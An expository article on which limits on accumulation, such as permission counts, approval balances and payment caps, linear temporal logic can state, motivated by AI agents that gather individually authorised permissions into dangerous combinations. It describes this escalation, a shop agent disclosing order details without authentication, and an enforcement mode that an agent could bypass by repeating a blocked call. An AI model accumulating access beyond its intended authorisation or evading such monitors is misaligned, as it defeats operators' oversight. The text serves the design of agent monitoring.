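# Prohibitions on accumulation that linear temporal logic cannot state

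## Traces, prohibitions and linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about the order of events in time. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for reasoning about programs, and engineers have since used it to specify, in a form software can check, what a system must never do or must eventually do. A prohibition on accumulation limits a total, such as how many permissions an agent may obtain, how much money it may pay out or how many times it may act without approval. Some of these prohibitions have an exact LTL formula, and others provably have none. The difference matters to companies that run AI agents, because an agent can do harm through a series of steps that its operators allow individually.

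### An agent that collects permissions

Suppose an AI agent administers a company's user accounts and supplier payments. On Monday it needs to correct a supplier's address and obtains write access to the supplier records. On Tuesday an invoice stalls, and the agent obtains the right to release payments. On Wednesday a disk fills up, and it obtains the right to delete old log files. Company policy allows each grant and each serves a real task, so a check that considers each request alone would approve all three. Yet by Wednesday evening the agent can change a supplier's bank details, pay the supplier and delete the record of having done so.

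*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls this pattern "capability creep" and defines it generally as a sequence of individually authorised tool calls whose compound effect exceeds the intended authorisation. The agent exploits no software flaw, and access controls that evaluate one call at a time miss the escalation. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) adds a variant in which the agent has no access to sensitive data but can approve someone else's access to it. A review of the agent's own permissions would also miss this variant.

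A related danger arises when an agent has private data, untrusted content and a channel to the outside at the same time. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) calls this danger "a property of what is held together, not of any single call". The paper's running example is a coding assistant that logs in to GitHub with a classic access token. The token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. Summarizing one repository's open issues needs two read-only tools.

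Parkinson and his co-authors also define the terms used here. A permission is an authorised operation on a resource, such as writing to one repository, and a grant is a decision that confers one or more permissions. In the examples below, every grant confers exactly one permission, so counting grants is the same as counting permissions.

### Traces and bad prefixes

An event is one recorded step of an agent, such as a tool call, together with its data (who acted, on what, and for how much). A trace is the sequence of events in one run. Developers differ in what they include in a trace. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system built to keep agents within ordering rules, which stores the inputs and outputs of each tool call and the state of the tools. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis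 and colleagues, 2026) also includes user and assistant messages, but leaves out the model's internal reasoning. A rule can use only what the trace records, so a limit on unapproved actions requires approvals to be recorded as events.

A rule divides all possible traces into allowed and forbidden ones. For most prohibitions, every forbidden trace contains an event after which nothing can make the trace allowed. *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) formalizes this with the bad prefix, a finite beginning of a trace that no infinite continuation can turn into an allowed trace. A rule is a safety property if every trace that breaks it has a bad prefix. The shortest bad prefix of a trace is called its minimal bad prefix, and it ends with the event an operator would have wanted to stop.

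"The agent never deletes the audit log" is a safety property, and any trace up to and including a deletion is a bad prefix. "The agent eventually gives back every permission" is not a safety property, because the agent may still return a permission later, however long it has held it, so no finite prefix is bad.

### The operators of linear temporal logic

LTL builds formulas from atomic propositions, which are true or false of a single event, such as "this event is a read" or "this event is a grant". The connectives not (¬), and (∧), or (∨) and if-then (→) combine them. Temporal operators relate one event to others on the same trace. In the table, φ and ψ stand for any formulas, and "now" means the event at which the formula is evaluated.

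| Operator | True now if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X φ (next) | φ is true at the following event | G (export → X log): a log entry comes directly after every export |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every event from now until then | ¬read U authenticate: no reading until the agent authenticates |
| F φ (eventually) | φ is true now or later | F logout: the agent logs out at some point |
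| G φ (always) | φ is true now and at every later event | G ¬delete_log: the agent never deletes the log |
| O φ (once) | φ is true now or was true earlier | G (delete → O approve): an approval precedes every deletion |
| φ S ψ (since) | ψ is true now or was true earlier, and φ has been true at every event after that | G (read → (¬logout S authenticate)): the agent reads only while logged in |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's first event. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) takes next and until as basic and defines the other future operators from them, with F φ as "true U φ" and G φ as "¬F ¬φ". The past operators, once and since, make many rules shorter but don't add to what LTL can state about a whole trace.

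They suit prohibitions well, because whether a risky act is allowed usually depends on what came before it. One of the attack chains that Kekatos and colleagues examined has four calls: `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion`, `delete`. This chain satisfies the rule "an approval precedes every deletion", since the confirmation comes before the deletion. If those two calls were swapped, the first three calls would already form a bad prefix, and the fourth would make no difference.

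The until operator in ¬read U authenticate requires authentication to occur eventually, so an agent that never reads and never authenticates violates the formula, even though it does no harm. That violation has no bad prefix, because authentication could always come next. The formula G (read → O authenticate) avoids both problems, since an idle agent satisfies it and every violation occurs at a definite moment. It also has the form that Kupferman and Vardi report from earlier work by Zohar Manna and Pnueli, who wrote safety formulas as "always" followed by a formula about the past.

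Logicians mostly define LTL on infinite traces, but any real run has produced only finitely many events so far. *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (Boker, Lehtinen and Sickert, 2022) gives one set of definitions for both cases, in which X φ is false at the last event of a finite trace because nothing follows it. Whether a formula has any models can depend on which kind of trace is used. *The Expressive Power of Linear-time Temporal Logic* (Kumar, 2010) gives the example G X true, "there is always a next event", which every infinite trace satisfies and no finite trace does. For a run still in progress, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart prefer three verdicts: false if no continuation can satisfy the formula, true if every continuation does, and inconclusive otherwise.

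### A finite automaton as a monitor

A monitor is a program that follows a trace event by event and reports a breach. The simplest kind is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each event. Here is one for "authenticate before reading", starting in the state Waiting:

| State | On authenticate | On read | On any other event | Verdict |
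|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Cleared | Breach | Waiting | inconclusive |
| Cleared | Cleared | Cleared | Cleared | true |
| Breach | Breach | Breach | Breach | false |

On the trace search, authenticate, read, the automaton stays in Waiting after search, moves to Cleared on authenticate, and remains there after read. On the trace search, read, it reaches Breach on read, and these two events are the minimal bad prefix. The monitor stores only its current state, which is one of three, however long the run is.

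Bauer and colleagues show how to build such a machine automatically from any LTL formula. Their machine has the fewest states of any deterministic monitor for that formula and reaches a verdict at the earliest possible event. Kfoury (2018), in *regular safety properties*, defines a regular safety property as one whose bad prefixes form a regular language, meaning that some finite automaton recognises them. Every safety property that LTL can express is therefore regular.

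The automaton above would have stopped a failure that Kamath and colleagues describe. In a simulated shop, a customer called Sofia Li asks to return a digital camera and supplies an order number. The agent, running under a guardrail called DynaGuard, immediately looked up the order and disclosed its details without establishing who was asking. Besides requiring authentication before the lookup, the shop must check that the person who authenticates owns the order. Otherwise, any customer with an account could read everybody's purchases. Agent-C's specification therefore compares the user identifier returned by the login with the owner of the requested order. Plain LTL cannot express "the same user" unless the customers are listed in advance. It could do so for a short, fixed list, but would need a separate proposition for each customer.

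### Six rules

Rules that limit totals differ in what a monitor must store between events. For the six rules below, this ranges from a small count to sums over names, amounts and times.

| Rule | Prohibition | A shortest breach | What a simple monitor stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole run contains at most three grants of a permission. | Four grants | The number of grants, up to three |
| 2 | The agent holds at most three permissions at once. A revocation when it holds none has no effect. | Four grants in a row | The number of permissions it holds, up to three |
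| 3 | High-risk actions so far never outnumber approvals so far. | One high-risk action with no approval before it | Approvals minus high-risk actions, a number without an upper bound |
| 4 | The agent obtains permissions on at most three different systems, which nobody lists in advance. | Grants on four different systems | The names of up to three systems |
| 5 | No payee receives more than 10,000 dollars in any 24 hours. | One payment of 10,001 dollars | Each payee's payments in the last 24 hours, with amounts and times |
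| 6 | The average number of permissions that the agent holds over the run never exceeds five. | Ten grants in a row | The number it holds now, the running total of that number, and the number of events |

Rules 1 and 2 differ once the agent gives permissions back. An agent that obtains and returns a permission four times breaks Rule 1 at the fourth grant but stays well below the limit in Rule 2. A company may well want both rules, because limiting the permissions an agent currently holds does little to limit what it has already seen. Parkinson and colleagues point out that information an agent has read stays in its context after it loses the right to read it. In their design, the risk properties of a permission stay attached to the session even after the permission lapses.

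The second sentence of Rule 2 stops the count from falling below zero. Otherwise, an agent could "revoke" five permissions it never had and then collect eight without breaking the rule. Before a breach, the count can therefore only be zero, one, two or three.

Rule 3 has the form of a standard example in the study of monitors. In *A Theory of Register Monitors*, Ferrère, Henzinger and Saraç (2018) consider a server that receives requests and issues grants, and require that the grants so far never outnumber the requests so far at any point in the trace. In Rule 3, approvals correspond to requests and high-risk actions to grants. The rule compares only totals, so a hundred approvals in the morning permit a hundred high-risk actions at night, including actions that none of the approvers had in mind. A company that wants each approval to match its own action needs a stricter rule.

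Rule 4 is the first to involve data values, which are items such as names or amounts that an event carries and that come from an unlimited supply. The monitor for Rule 4 only has to check whether a system's name is new, since a second permission on the same system doesn't count. Rule 5 also requires addition and a clock. Four payments of 3,000 dollars to one payee within 24 hours break it, although any three of them are allowed. The 24-hour window slides, so 6,000 dollars at 11 p.m. and another 6,000 at 1 a.m. also break the rule, even though the payments fall on different calendar days.

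For Rule 6, write h₁ for the number of permissions the agent holds after the first event, h₂ for the number after the second, and so on. The rule then requires h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ ≤ 5n for every n. Nine grants in a row give holdings of 1 to 9, which sum to 45 and average exactly five. The tenth raises the sum to 55 and the average to 5.5, which breaks the rule. An agent can therefore hold nine permissions without breaking the rule, and far more after a long stretch with few. Ferrère and colleagues build a monitor for the same kind of average, over a server's pending requests, using three integer registers and a test after each event. The word "never" makes Rule 6 a safety property. If only the long-run average counted, an agent could exceed five for a month and bring the average down afterwards, so any finite trace could still be extended to satisfy the rule.

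All six rules are safety properties, so each breach has a first event at which the trace becomes bad.

### Three questions about a rule

People who say a rule language takes a lot of computation may be referring to any of three problems. One is satisfiability, which is the problem of deciding whether any trace obeys a given set of rules. Suppose the company adopts Rule 1 and also requires the agent to obtain a separate permission on each of five servers. No run can comply with both, and the company would like to know that before it deploys anything.

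Model checking determines whether every trace a system can produce obeys a rule. It requires a description of the system. Kumar uses a finite automaton that generates the traces, while Kupferman and Vardi use a set of states with transitions between them. The number of states can become unmanageably large, and nobody has a faithful description of this kind for an agent built on a language model. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes verification of such whole systems as currently impractical. One can still model the permission system around the agent and treat the agent as free to attempt any call at any time. The resulting guarantee about the permission system holds however the agent behaves.

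Monitoring evaluates a rule only on the trace of the current run. Bauer and colleagues stress that it works on black boxes, systems whose insides nobody can inspect, and that in most logics it is a far easier problem than model checking. However, the monitor uses memory and computing time while the agent works. A monitor in their sense only detects violations. Enforcement is a further step, which blocks or changes an event before it takes effect. Agent-C does this by testing each proposed tool call against the trace before the call runs.

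The three problems can differ enormously in difficulty for the same language. A programmer can write a monitor for Rule 3 in a few lines, with one counter, but for some languages rich enough to express sums over data, no algorithm can decide satisfiability for every set of rules. This is a serious problem for a company that wants to check its policies for contradictions in advance. It does not affect a company that only wants to monitor the run, for which the concern is that a monitor for Rule 5 needs memory that grows with the number of payees.

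Researchers who favour different formalisms in effect disagree about how much a rule language must be able to express. Some would stay with LTL because they think most real limits are fixed numbers over known kinds of event. Others want logics that count, add and average, or first-order temporal logic, which can refer to "the same payee" without a list of payees. Still others prefer automata with registers, which are memory cells that hold a name or an integer. *SoK* gives a small example on which they would disagree, a cap on the rate of false alarms over a rolling window. LTL over past events has no arithmetic for such a rate, so the engineer must either encode the window as a finite set of cases or use a language that can compute the rate.

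## The case for linear temporal logic when limits are fixed in advance

Many limits in a company's policy are numbers that someone chose before the agent started, such as three permissions, ten refunds or twenty deletions. If the number stays the same throughout the run, and the company can list in advance the kinds of event that count towards it, LTL can state the limit exactly. A company that stays with LTL gets monitors that are plain finite automata, and it can use the tools that engineers have built for the logic over decades. However, formulas for large limits are long, and an automaton that tracks several limits at once can have trillions of states.

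### Counting to three

Rule 1 allows at most three grants in the whole run. With g for "this event is a grant", its formula is:

¬F(g ∧ XF(g ∧ XF(g ∧ XF g)))

In English, this formula reads "It never happens that there is a grant, and later another grant, and later another, and later yet another." The part after ¬ describes four grants in order, and the negation forbids them. Each X moves the search on to the next event, which is necessary because F also covers the present event. Without the X operators, the part after ¬ would be F(g ∧ F(g ∧ F(g ∧ F g))), which is true of a trace with only one grant because that grant can match every g.

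Events between the grants make no difference, because F skips over them. The trace grant, read, grant, read, grant obeys the rule, and one more grant at any later time completes a bad prefix. Not counting brackets, the formula has 15 symbols, and each additional permitted grant adds four more (∧, X, F and g). A limit of 100 therefore takes 403 symbols, which a computer can easily store, though they are tedious to read.

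The same idea works for a much wider range of limits. In *Counting LTL*, Laroussinie, Meyer and Petonnet (2010) add counts to the until operator and prove that every formula of the extended logic has an equivalent in ordinary LTL. A count may be a weighted sum if the weights are positive whole numbers and the limit is a fixed number.

Suppose a company gives its agent a risk budget of 10 points, where reading a customer record uses one point and exporting a file uses three. The rule is reads + 3 × exports ≤ 10. The translation lowers the limit at each counted event. After an export, the rest of the trace must satisfy reads + 3 × exports ≤ 7. A read then lowers the limit to 6, and two more exports bring it down to 0. Any further read or export would push the limit below zero, and since a sum of counts can't be negative, the rule would then be broken whatever happened next.

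Before a breach, the remaining budget can take only eleven values, from 10 down to 0, so eleven formulas are enough. Bₘ means "the agent will exceed a remaining budget of m points". B₀ is F(read ∨ export), because either event exceeds an empty budget. B₁ is F((read ∧ X B₀) ∨ export), because a read uses up the last point and an export exceeds the budget on its own. The list continues up to B₁₀, which is F((read ∧ X B₉) ∨ (export ∧ X B₇)), and the whole rule is ¬B₁₀. Each formula refers only to formulas with a smaller budget, so substituting them into one another leaves a single LTL formula with no arithmetic.

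The weights have to be positive for this to work. If some event gave points back, B₁₀ would refer to B₁₁, which would refer to B₁₂, and the substitution would never end. Positive weights still cover many limits, including some on money. To cap total payments to one named supplier at 10,000 dollars over the whole run, an engineer could introduce a proposition for each whole-dollar amount and use the amount as its weight. This takes 10,001 formulas instead of eleven.

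### A count that goes down as well as up

Rule 2 limits the permissions that the agent holds at the same time, so a revocation does give something back, and lowering the limit step by step no longer works. LTL can state Rule 2 all the same. The proof starts from the rule's monitor, whose state is the number of permissions held, or V after a violation:

| State | On grant | On revoke | On any other event |
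|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | V | 2 | 3 |
| V | V | V | V |

LTL can state exactly those properties that counter-free automata recognise, so a finite automaton alone doesn't guarantee an LTL formula. In the definition that Boker and colleagues use, an automaton is counter-free if, for every state and every word (a finite sequence of events), whenever reading the word several times in a row leads from the state back to itself, reading it once does too. An automaton that records whether the number of grants so far is odd or even is not counter-free, because one grant switches its state and two grants restore it. The monitor for Rule 2 also returns to earlier states, so one has to show that it is counter-free.

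To show this, we can order the states 0, 1, 2, 3, V. A grant sends them to 1, 2, 3, V, V, and a revocation sends them to 0, 0, 1, 2, V. Neither list ever decreases, so a grant or revocation can merge two states but cannot reverse their order. Other events leave every state unchanged. Therefore, no sequence of events can reverse the order of two states.

Suppose that repeating some word took the monitor from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1. State 2 is below state 3, so the word must send 2 to a lower state than 3. But it sends 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, which reverses their order. Any other cycle fails for the same reason, because it must go both up and down, and wherever it changes direction the word reverses the order of two states.

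*Checking Whether an Automaton Is Monotonic Is NP-complete* (Szykuła, 2014) uses this argument and calls automata with such an order monotonic. Every monotonic automaton is aperiodic, another word for counter-free. There is a matching criterion for languages, meaning sets of words. A language is star-free if an expression can describe it using union, intersection, complement and concatenation, but no operator for unlimited repetition. *Syntactic Complexity of Star-Free Languages* (2011) states that a language is star-free exactly when no word causes a cycle longer than one among the states of its smallest automaton. The star-free languages are also the languages that LTL can state. The argument does not depend on the number three, so LTL can also state a limit of 300 permissions held at once.

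The order argument proves that a formula exists without producing it. One can build a formula in steps, with r for "this event is a revocation":

| Name | Formula | True at an event that starts |
|---|---|---|
| rise₂ | g ∧ X(¬r U g) | two grants with no revocation between them |
| fall₂ | r ∧ X(¬g U r) | two revocations with no grant between them |
| rise₃ | rise₂ ∧ X(¬fall₂ U rise₂) | a net gain of three permissions |
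| fall₃ | fall₂ ∧ X(¬rise₂ U fall₂) | a net loss of three permissions |
| rise₄ | rise₃ ∧ X(¬fall₃ U rise₃) | a net gain of four permissions |

Rule 2 is then ¬F rise₄. On the trace grant, grant, revoke, grant, grant, the agent holds 1, 2, 1, 2 and then 3 permissions. The formula rise₃ is true at the first event, because two grants in a row are followed by another two, with no two consecutive revocations in between. One more grant would make rise₄ true and break the rule. Revocations made while the agent holds nothing can't offset later grants, because a gain of four can be counted from any grant.

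This formula has 81 symbols when written out in full, and its length triples each time the limit rises by one. A limit of 20 would take 3²¹ symbols, or about ten billion. A program that stores each repeated part only once needs 39 definitions for the same limit, so the written length overstates the difficulty.

Research on nested brackets supports the result. If an opening bracket stands for a grant and a closing bracket for a revocation, a limit on permissions held is a limit on how deeply brackets may nest. *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal, 2020) defines a series of languages with such limits. The first is D₁ = (ab)*, in which every a is followed directly by a b, and each later language, Dₙ = (a Dₙ₋₁ b)*, allows one more level of nesting. All of them are star-free, although their definitions use the repetition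 operator. They differ slightly from Rule 2, because Dₙ also requires the agent to return every permission by the end and never to revoke one it doesn't hold. The order argument covers Rule 2 without these extra conditions.

Bhattamishra and colleagues also give the dot-depth of Dₙ as n. Dot-depth is roughly the number of times a star-free expression has to alternate between concatenation and the operations union, intersection and complement. Knast and Brzozowski (1978), in *The dot-depth hierarchy of star-free languages is infinite*, proved that this scale has no top level. *Generic Results for Concatenation Hierarchies* (2017) states that each level contains strictly more languages than the one before when there are at least two kinds of event. Every fixed limit on permissions held therefore has a star-free description, but no single level of dot-depth is enough for all limits.

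### What large limits cost

A cleverer formula can't avoid all of this growth. Consider a rule against too many high-risk actions in a row, where an approval resets the count. With h for a high-risk action and p for an approval, the following formula forbids four high-risk actions with no approval between them:

¬F(h ∧ X(¬p U (h ∧ X(¬p U (h ∧ X(¬p U h))))))

Laroussinie and colleagues cite an earlier proof that any LTL formula for "k occurrences of a with no b between them" needs at least k−1 nested until operators. For 1,000 high-risk actions in a row, that means at least 999 levels of nesting. Their counting logic states the same condition using the number 1,000, which takes ten binary digits. The gap is exponential because each extra digit roughly doubles the nesting that LTL needs.

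Boker and colleagues find the same for the simplest count, the number of events in a run. A formula that allows only runs of at most 100 events needs at least 100 levels of temporal operators, and a formula of about that size is enough. A deterministic automaton for the same limit needs about one state per event counted. For a single limit, an LTL formula and a finite automaton are therefore about the same size, and both are far larger than the limit written as a number.

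For counter-free automata in general, the guarantee is much weaker. The translation by Boker and colleagues produces a formula whose length is at most triple exponential in the size of the automaton, though automata as regular as those for Rules 1 and 2 have much shorter formulas. The translation keeps safety rules in the safety fragment of LTL, so an engineer who starts from a monitor won't get a formula that only an infinite trace could violate.

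Several limits together are a bigger problem than one large limit. Suppose a company sets ten separate limits of 20, one each on refunds, deletions, exports and seven other actions. Ten formulas joined by "and" can express this in fewer than 900 symbols. But a single automaton for all ten limits needs a state for each combination of counts. Each count has 21 permitted values, from 0 to 20, so there are 21¹⁰ combinations, or about 1.7 × 10¹³. The translation by Laroussinie and colleagues grows in the same way, producing on the order of Mᵐ different constraints, where M is the largest limit and m is the number of limits combined in one constraint.

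Ten small counters hold the same information. Each needs five bits, so all ten fit into seven bytes. The number of states measures the size of a complete transition table, which a running monitor doesn't need if it can compute the next state by adding one to a counter. The monitor could also run ten automata side by side, each with 22 states, including the violation state. The combined automaton is needed only to analyse all ten limits together, for instance to check in advance whether they conflict.

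Rule 4 becomes expressible in LTL once somebody lists the systems in advance. Suppose there are 50, and the agent may obtain permissions on at most three of them. A monitor must record which systems the agent has already used. There is one way to have used none, 50 to have used one, 1,225 to have used two and 19,600 to have used three, which makes 20,876 states without a violation. Every deterministic automaton for the rule needs at least this many, because for any two different sets, some continuation breaks the rule after one but not after the other.

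A computer handles 20,876 states easily, but a limit of ten systems out of 50 raises the number to about 13.4 billion. A program that stores the names of the systems instead needs a list of at most ten entries. The most direct LTL formula is also awkward. For the limit of three, it has to forbid each of the 230,300 possible sets of four systems separately, and somebody has to generate it again if the company adds a 51st system.

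### Keeping the count outside the formula

A developer can avoid most of this difficulty by counting in ordinary code. The code keeps the number of grants in a variable and sets a proposition, say over_limit, to true as soon as the number exceeds three. Rule 1 then becomes G ¬over_limit, which is just as short for a limit of three million.

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) builds such counts into a rule language for AI agents that use tools. Its framework records each tool call's name, arguments, result and position in the trace. The predicate CalledN takes a tool, a number and a comparison, so CalledN(grant, 3, ≤) is true if the trace contains at most three calls to the tool "grant". Before a call runs, the framework appends it to the trace and evaluates the rules on the extended trace. With this limit as a rule, it would detect the fourth grant before the agent received the permission.

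CalledN can't subtract revocations from grants, so Rule 2 requires the more general option of a predicate that developers program themselves. It can be any function that takes the trace, the current position and a record of statistics such as token counts, and returns true or false. A few lines of code would cover Rule 2, and could also cover Rule 3, with its unbounded balance, or the sums of money in Rule 5.

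This flexibility weakens AgentLTL as evidence for LTL. When a function does the arithmetic, the temporal part of the rule may amount to the word "always", and the company is relying on a program with counters. The company also loses some of the benefit of having a formula. Software that analyses formulas can discover from ¬F(g ∧ XF(g ∧ XF(g ∧ XF g))) that Rule 1 contradicts a requirement to obtain permissions on five servers. It can't discover this from G ¬over_limit, because that formula doesn't connect over_limit with grants. This loss doesn't matter if the formula is used only for monitoring.

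Elkoussy and Perez tested seven language models on procedures made of simple arithmetic tools, with 360 runs per model in each setting. Their count rules required an exact number of calls to a tool, or none if the tool was forbidden. Without enforcement, the models satisfied between 86% and 98% of the count checks, but only between 11% and 69% of the checks on the overall order of calls.

The result doesn't carry over directly to limits on accumulation. A model that follows a recipe has little reason to make extra calls, whereas an agent that collects permissions may have a plausible reason for each one. Elkoussy and Perez state that the rules they tested do not include constraints on resource consumption. A company would also have to choose the enforcement mode carefully. In block-and-warn mode, the framework blocks a violating call and warns the agent. If the agent's next call is identical,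 the framework treats it as a deliberate override and executes it, so an agent could exceed any limit by repeating each blocked call.

### Fifteen policies that fit

The argument for LTL is strongest if the policies that companies actually want are simple. Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, offer some evidence on this. Agentproof extracts the workflow of an agent, as a graph of possible steps, from four common development frameworks and checks policies against it. Its policy language has seven forms, all of which belong to the safety fragment of LTL, and each compiles into a finite automaton. Xavier and colleagues wrote 15 policies, and all of them fit:

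| Form | Meaning | Policies | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| G !a | a never occurs | 3 | 2 |
| a -> F b | after a, b must occur before a occurs again | 5 | 3 |
| a U b | a holds at every step until b occurs | 1 | 3 |
| a -> F[<=k] b | after a, b must occur within k steps | 2 | k + 2 |
| a -> F b -> F c | after a, b and then c must occur before a occurs again | 1 | one more than the length of the chain |
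| (A) AND (B) | both rules hold | 2 | states of A × states of B |
| (A) OR (B) | at least one rule holds | 1 | states of A × states of B |

Both kinds of check need little computation because the automata are small. At run time, the monitors processed about 247,000 events per second. Before any run, Agentproof combined each policy with each of 18 workflows, and no combination had more than 24 states. This advance check found that one workflow lacked a human review after an email draft. Ten randomly generated traces of that workflow had all missed the faulty path. The authors wrote the 18 workflows themselves and deliberately included typical defects.

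The perfect fit of the policies is less impressive given how Xavier and colleagues chose them. They based several on outside sources, including the EU's data protection regulation, the SOC 2 auditing criteria and a list of security risks from the OWASP Foundation. But they had also designed the language, and they selected the policies to cover six domains and use all seven forms. As they acknowledge, requirements that did not fit the grammar "were unlikely to be proposed".

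The deployment policy shows how a requirement can change to fit the language it is written in. The policy is `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, and its automaton reports a violation only if a second deployment occurs before an approval, so the first deployment needs no approval. Because the language has no past operators, it can't require approval before deployment, as the LTL formula `G (deploy → O approve)` does. Agentproof can enforce prior approval with a separate check that every path to a sensitive tool passes through a human step.

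None of the seven forms can state "at most three". The closest is a -> F b, which allows at most one occurrence of a between two occurrences of b, the smallest case of the rule against high-risk actions in a row. Since all 15 policies fit the grammar, none can set a limit of two or more on a total. Agentproof thus supports the view that many ordering rules for agents need only a small part of LTL. It does not show how often companies need limits on totals, or how large those limits would be. Xavier and colleagues call for a systematic survey of safety requirements from independent production deployments, which could answer both questions.

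## Limits that no formula of linear temporal logic can state

LTL can state any limit that is fixed in advance over known kinds of event, so *Model Checking for Flat Systems*, a dissertation on counting in temporal logic, is too sweeping when it lists LTL among the logics that "lack the ability to count". But some rules about totals have no LTL formula of any length, because they require counting in cycles, tracking a balance that can grow without bound, or referring to data values that nobody listed in advance. Limits that change during the run and limits on an average also involve an unbounded number or an unlisted value.

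### Every third payment

A company with few reviewers might decide that a person must review every third payment and may review the others. Payments 3, 6, 9 and so on then need a review. A finite automaton can monitor this rule with four states, starting in state 1, where V again stands for a violation:

| State | On a reviewed payment | On an unreviewed payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
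| 3 | 1 | V |
| V | V | V |

Starting from state 1, the automaton returns to state 1 after three reviewed payments in a row but not after one, so it is not counter-free. No smaller automaton can monitor the rule, so no LTL formula can state it.

Wolper (1983), in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, proved this without automata. Let Tᵢ be the trace that starts with i reviewed payments, continues with one unreviewed payment, and then has only reviewed payments for ever. Wolper's theorem says that a formula with n next operators has the same truth value on every Tᵢ with i > n. The proof builds the formula up from its parts:

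- The proposition "this payment is reviewed" is true at the start of every Tᵢ with i > 0.
- If φ has the same truth value on all these traces, and so does ψ, then the same holds for ¬φ and φ ∧ ψ.
- X φ is true on Tᵢ if φ is true once we remove the first event, which leaves Tᵢ₋₁. Since φ has one next operator fewer, the theorem for φ covers Tᵢ₋₁.
- For φ U ψ, we remove events one at a time and pass through Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₁ and so on down to Tₙ₊₁. On all of these, φ has one constant truth value and ψ has another. If ψ is true, φ U ψ is true at once. If both are false, φ U ψ is false. If only φ is true, the result depends on the trace from Tₙ onwards, which is the same for every i.

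Suppose that a formula with ten next operators stated the company's rule. The unreviewed payment is number 12 in T₁₁, which breaks the rule, and number 13 in T₁₂, which doesn't. The formula has the same truth value on both traces, so it gives the wrong result for one of them. The argument works for any number of next operators and for any cycle of two or more events. Past operators don't help, because they add nothing to what LTL can state about a whole trace.

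LTL fails here only because the company may also review other payments. If extra reviews were forbidden, each review would mark a position in the cycle, and a formula could require exactly two unreviewed payments between one review and the next. Wolper gives the corresponding formula for every second event and points out that this formula wrongly rejects a trace in which the event always occurs.

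Logicians had called LTL "expressively complete" because Hans Kamp proved in 1968 that a temporal logic with until can state everything first-order logic can about the order of events. Wolper thought the term was a poor choice for computer science. *Weighted first-order logic, weighted aperiodic automata, and more* (Gastin, 2025) lists this first-order logic as equivalent to LTL, so first-order logic cannot state the rule about every third payment either.

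The rule that every third payment must be reviewed is easy to write in other notations. A regular expression can repeat the pattern "any payment, any payment, reviewed payment" forever. Wolper extends LTL with an operator for each pattern that a simple kind of grammar can generate, and shows that this makes satisfiability no harder in the worst case. Lodaya and Sreejith, in *LTL can be more succinct*, use modulo operators, which test the remainder when a count is divided by a fixed number. In their logic the rule is G((payment ∧ #payment ≡ 0 (mod 3)) → reviewed), where #payment is the number of payments up to and including the current one.

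A company that only wants to limit unreviewed payments does not need these extensions. "Never three unreviewed payments in a row" has an LTL formula. Like the fixed schedule, this rule guarantees at least one review among any three consecutive payments, but it does not specify which payments are reviewed.

### A balance without an upper limit

Under Rule 3, high-risk actions so far must never outnumber approvals so far. Suppose a finite automaton with 1,000 states could monitor this rule. We run it on 1,001 traces, which consist of no approvals, one approval, two approvals and so on up to 1,000. There are more traces than states, so at least two traces must end in the same state, say those with 400 and 700 approvals.

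If 700 high-risk actions now follow, all of them obey the rule in the trace with 700 approvals, but the 401st breaks it in the trace with 400. The automaton was in the same state after 400 approvals as after 700, and it then reads the same actions, so it reaches the same verdict on both traces and is wrong about one of them. The same argument works against a larger automaton if the list of traces is longer. In general, for any i < j, a run of j high-risk actions is acceptable after j approvals but not after i, so the automaton would need a separate state for every number of approvals.

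Rule 3 has no LTL formula because every safety property in LTL has a finite automaton, and a monitor for Rule 3 needs a counter that can grow without limit. Regular expressions and modulo operators can express the cyclic rule but not Rule 3, because they also describe only what finite automata can recognise.

Such balances occur in ordinary programming. Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi (2016), in *Comparing Trace Expressions and Linear Temporal Logic for Runtime Verification*, consider a stack, a list where a program adds items (push) and removes the latest one (pop). The number of pops may never exceed the number of pushes. Rule 3 is the same constraint, with approvals as pushes and high-risk actions as pops.

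Ancona and colleagues state the rule in trace expressions, a notation first devised for monitoring interactions between software agents. The expression changes as the monitor reads events, and each push adds a part that permits one later pop, so the expression can grow with the balance. They prove that trace expressions can reproduce the monitoring verdicts of every LTL formula, and that some trace expressions give verdicts no LTL formula can reproduce.

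A company can also avoid the problem by changing the rule. If at most 20 unused approvals remain valid and any further ones lapse, the balance stays between 0 and 20. The order argument for Rule 2 then applies, so an LTL formula exists. The cap also makes the policy safer, because the agent can no longer save up more than 20 approvals.

### Names that nobody listed

Rule 4 allows permissions on at most three different systems, which nobody lists in advance. An LTL formula contains only finitely many atomic propositions, so whatever formula an engineer proposes, there are systems that it doesn't name. Call four of them A, B, C and D, and compare two traces:

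- grants on A, B, C and then D, which break Rule 4
- grants on A, B, C and then A again, which obey it

The formula names neither A nor D, so each of its propositions has the same truth value at the fourth event of both traces, whether the grant is on A or on D. The other events are identical, so the formula is either true of both traces or false of both, and it must misclassify one of them.

Spelling the names out, one character per event, makes the set of events finite, but linear temporal logic still can't state the rule. Ferrère and colleagues discuss a rule of this form in which no key may appear twice and each key arrives as a series of binary digits. A monitor has to store earlier keys for comparison, and keys can have any length, so no fixed number of states is enough.

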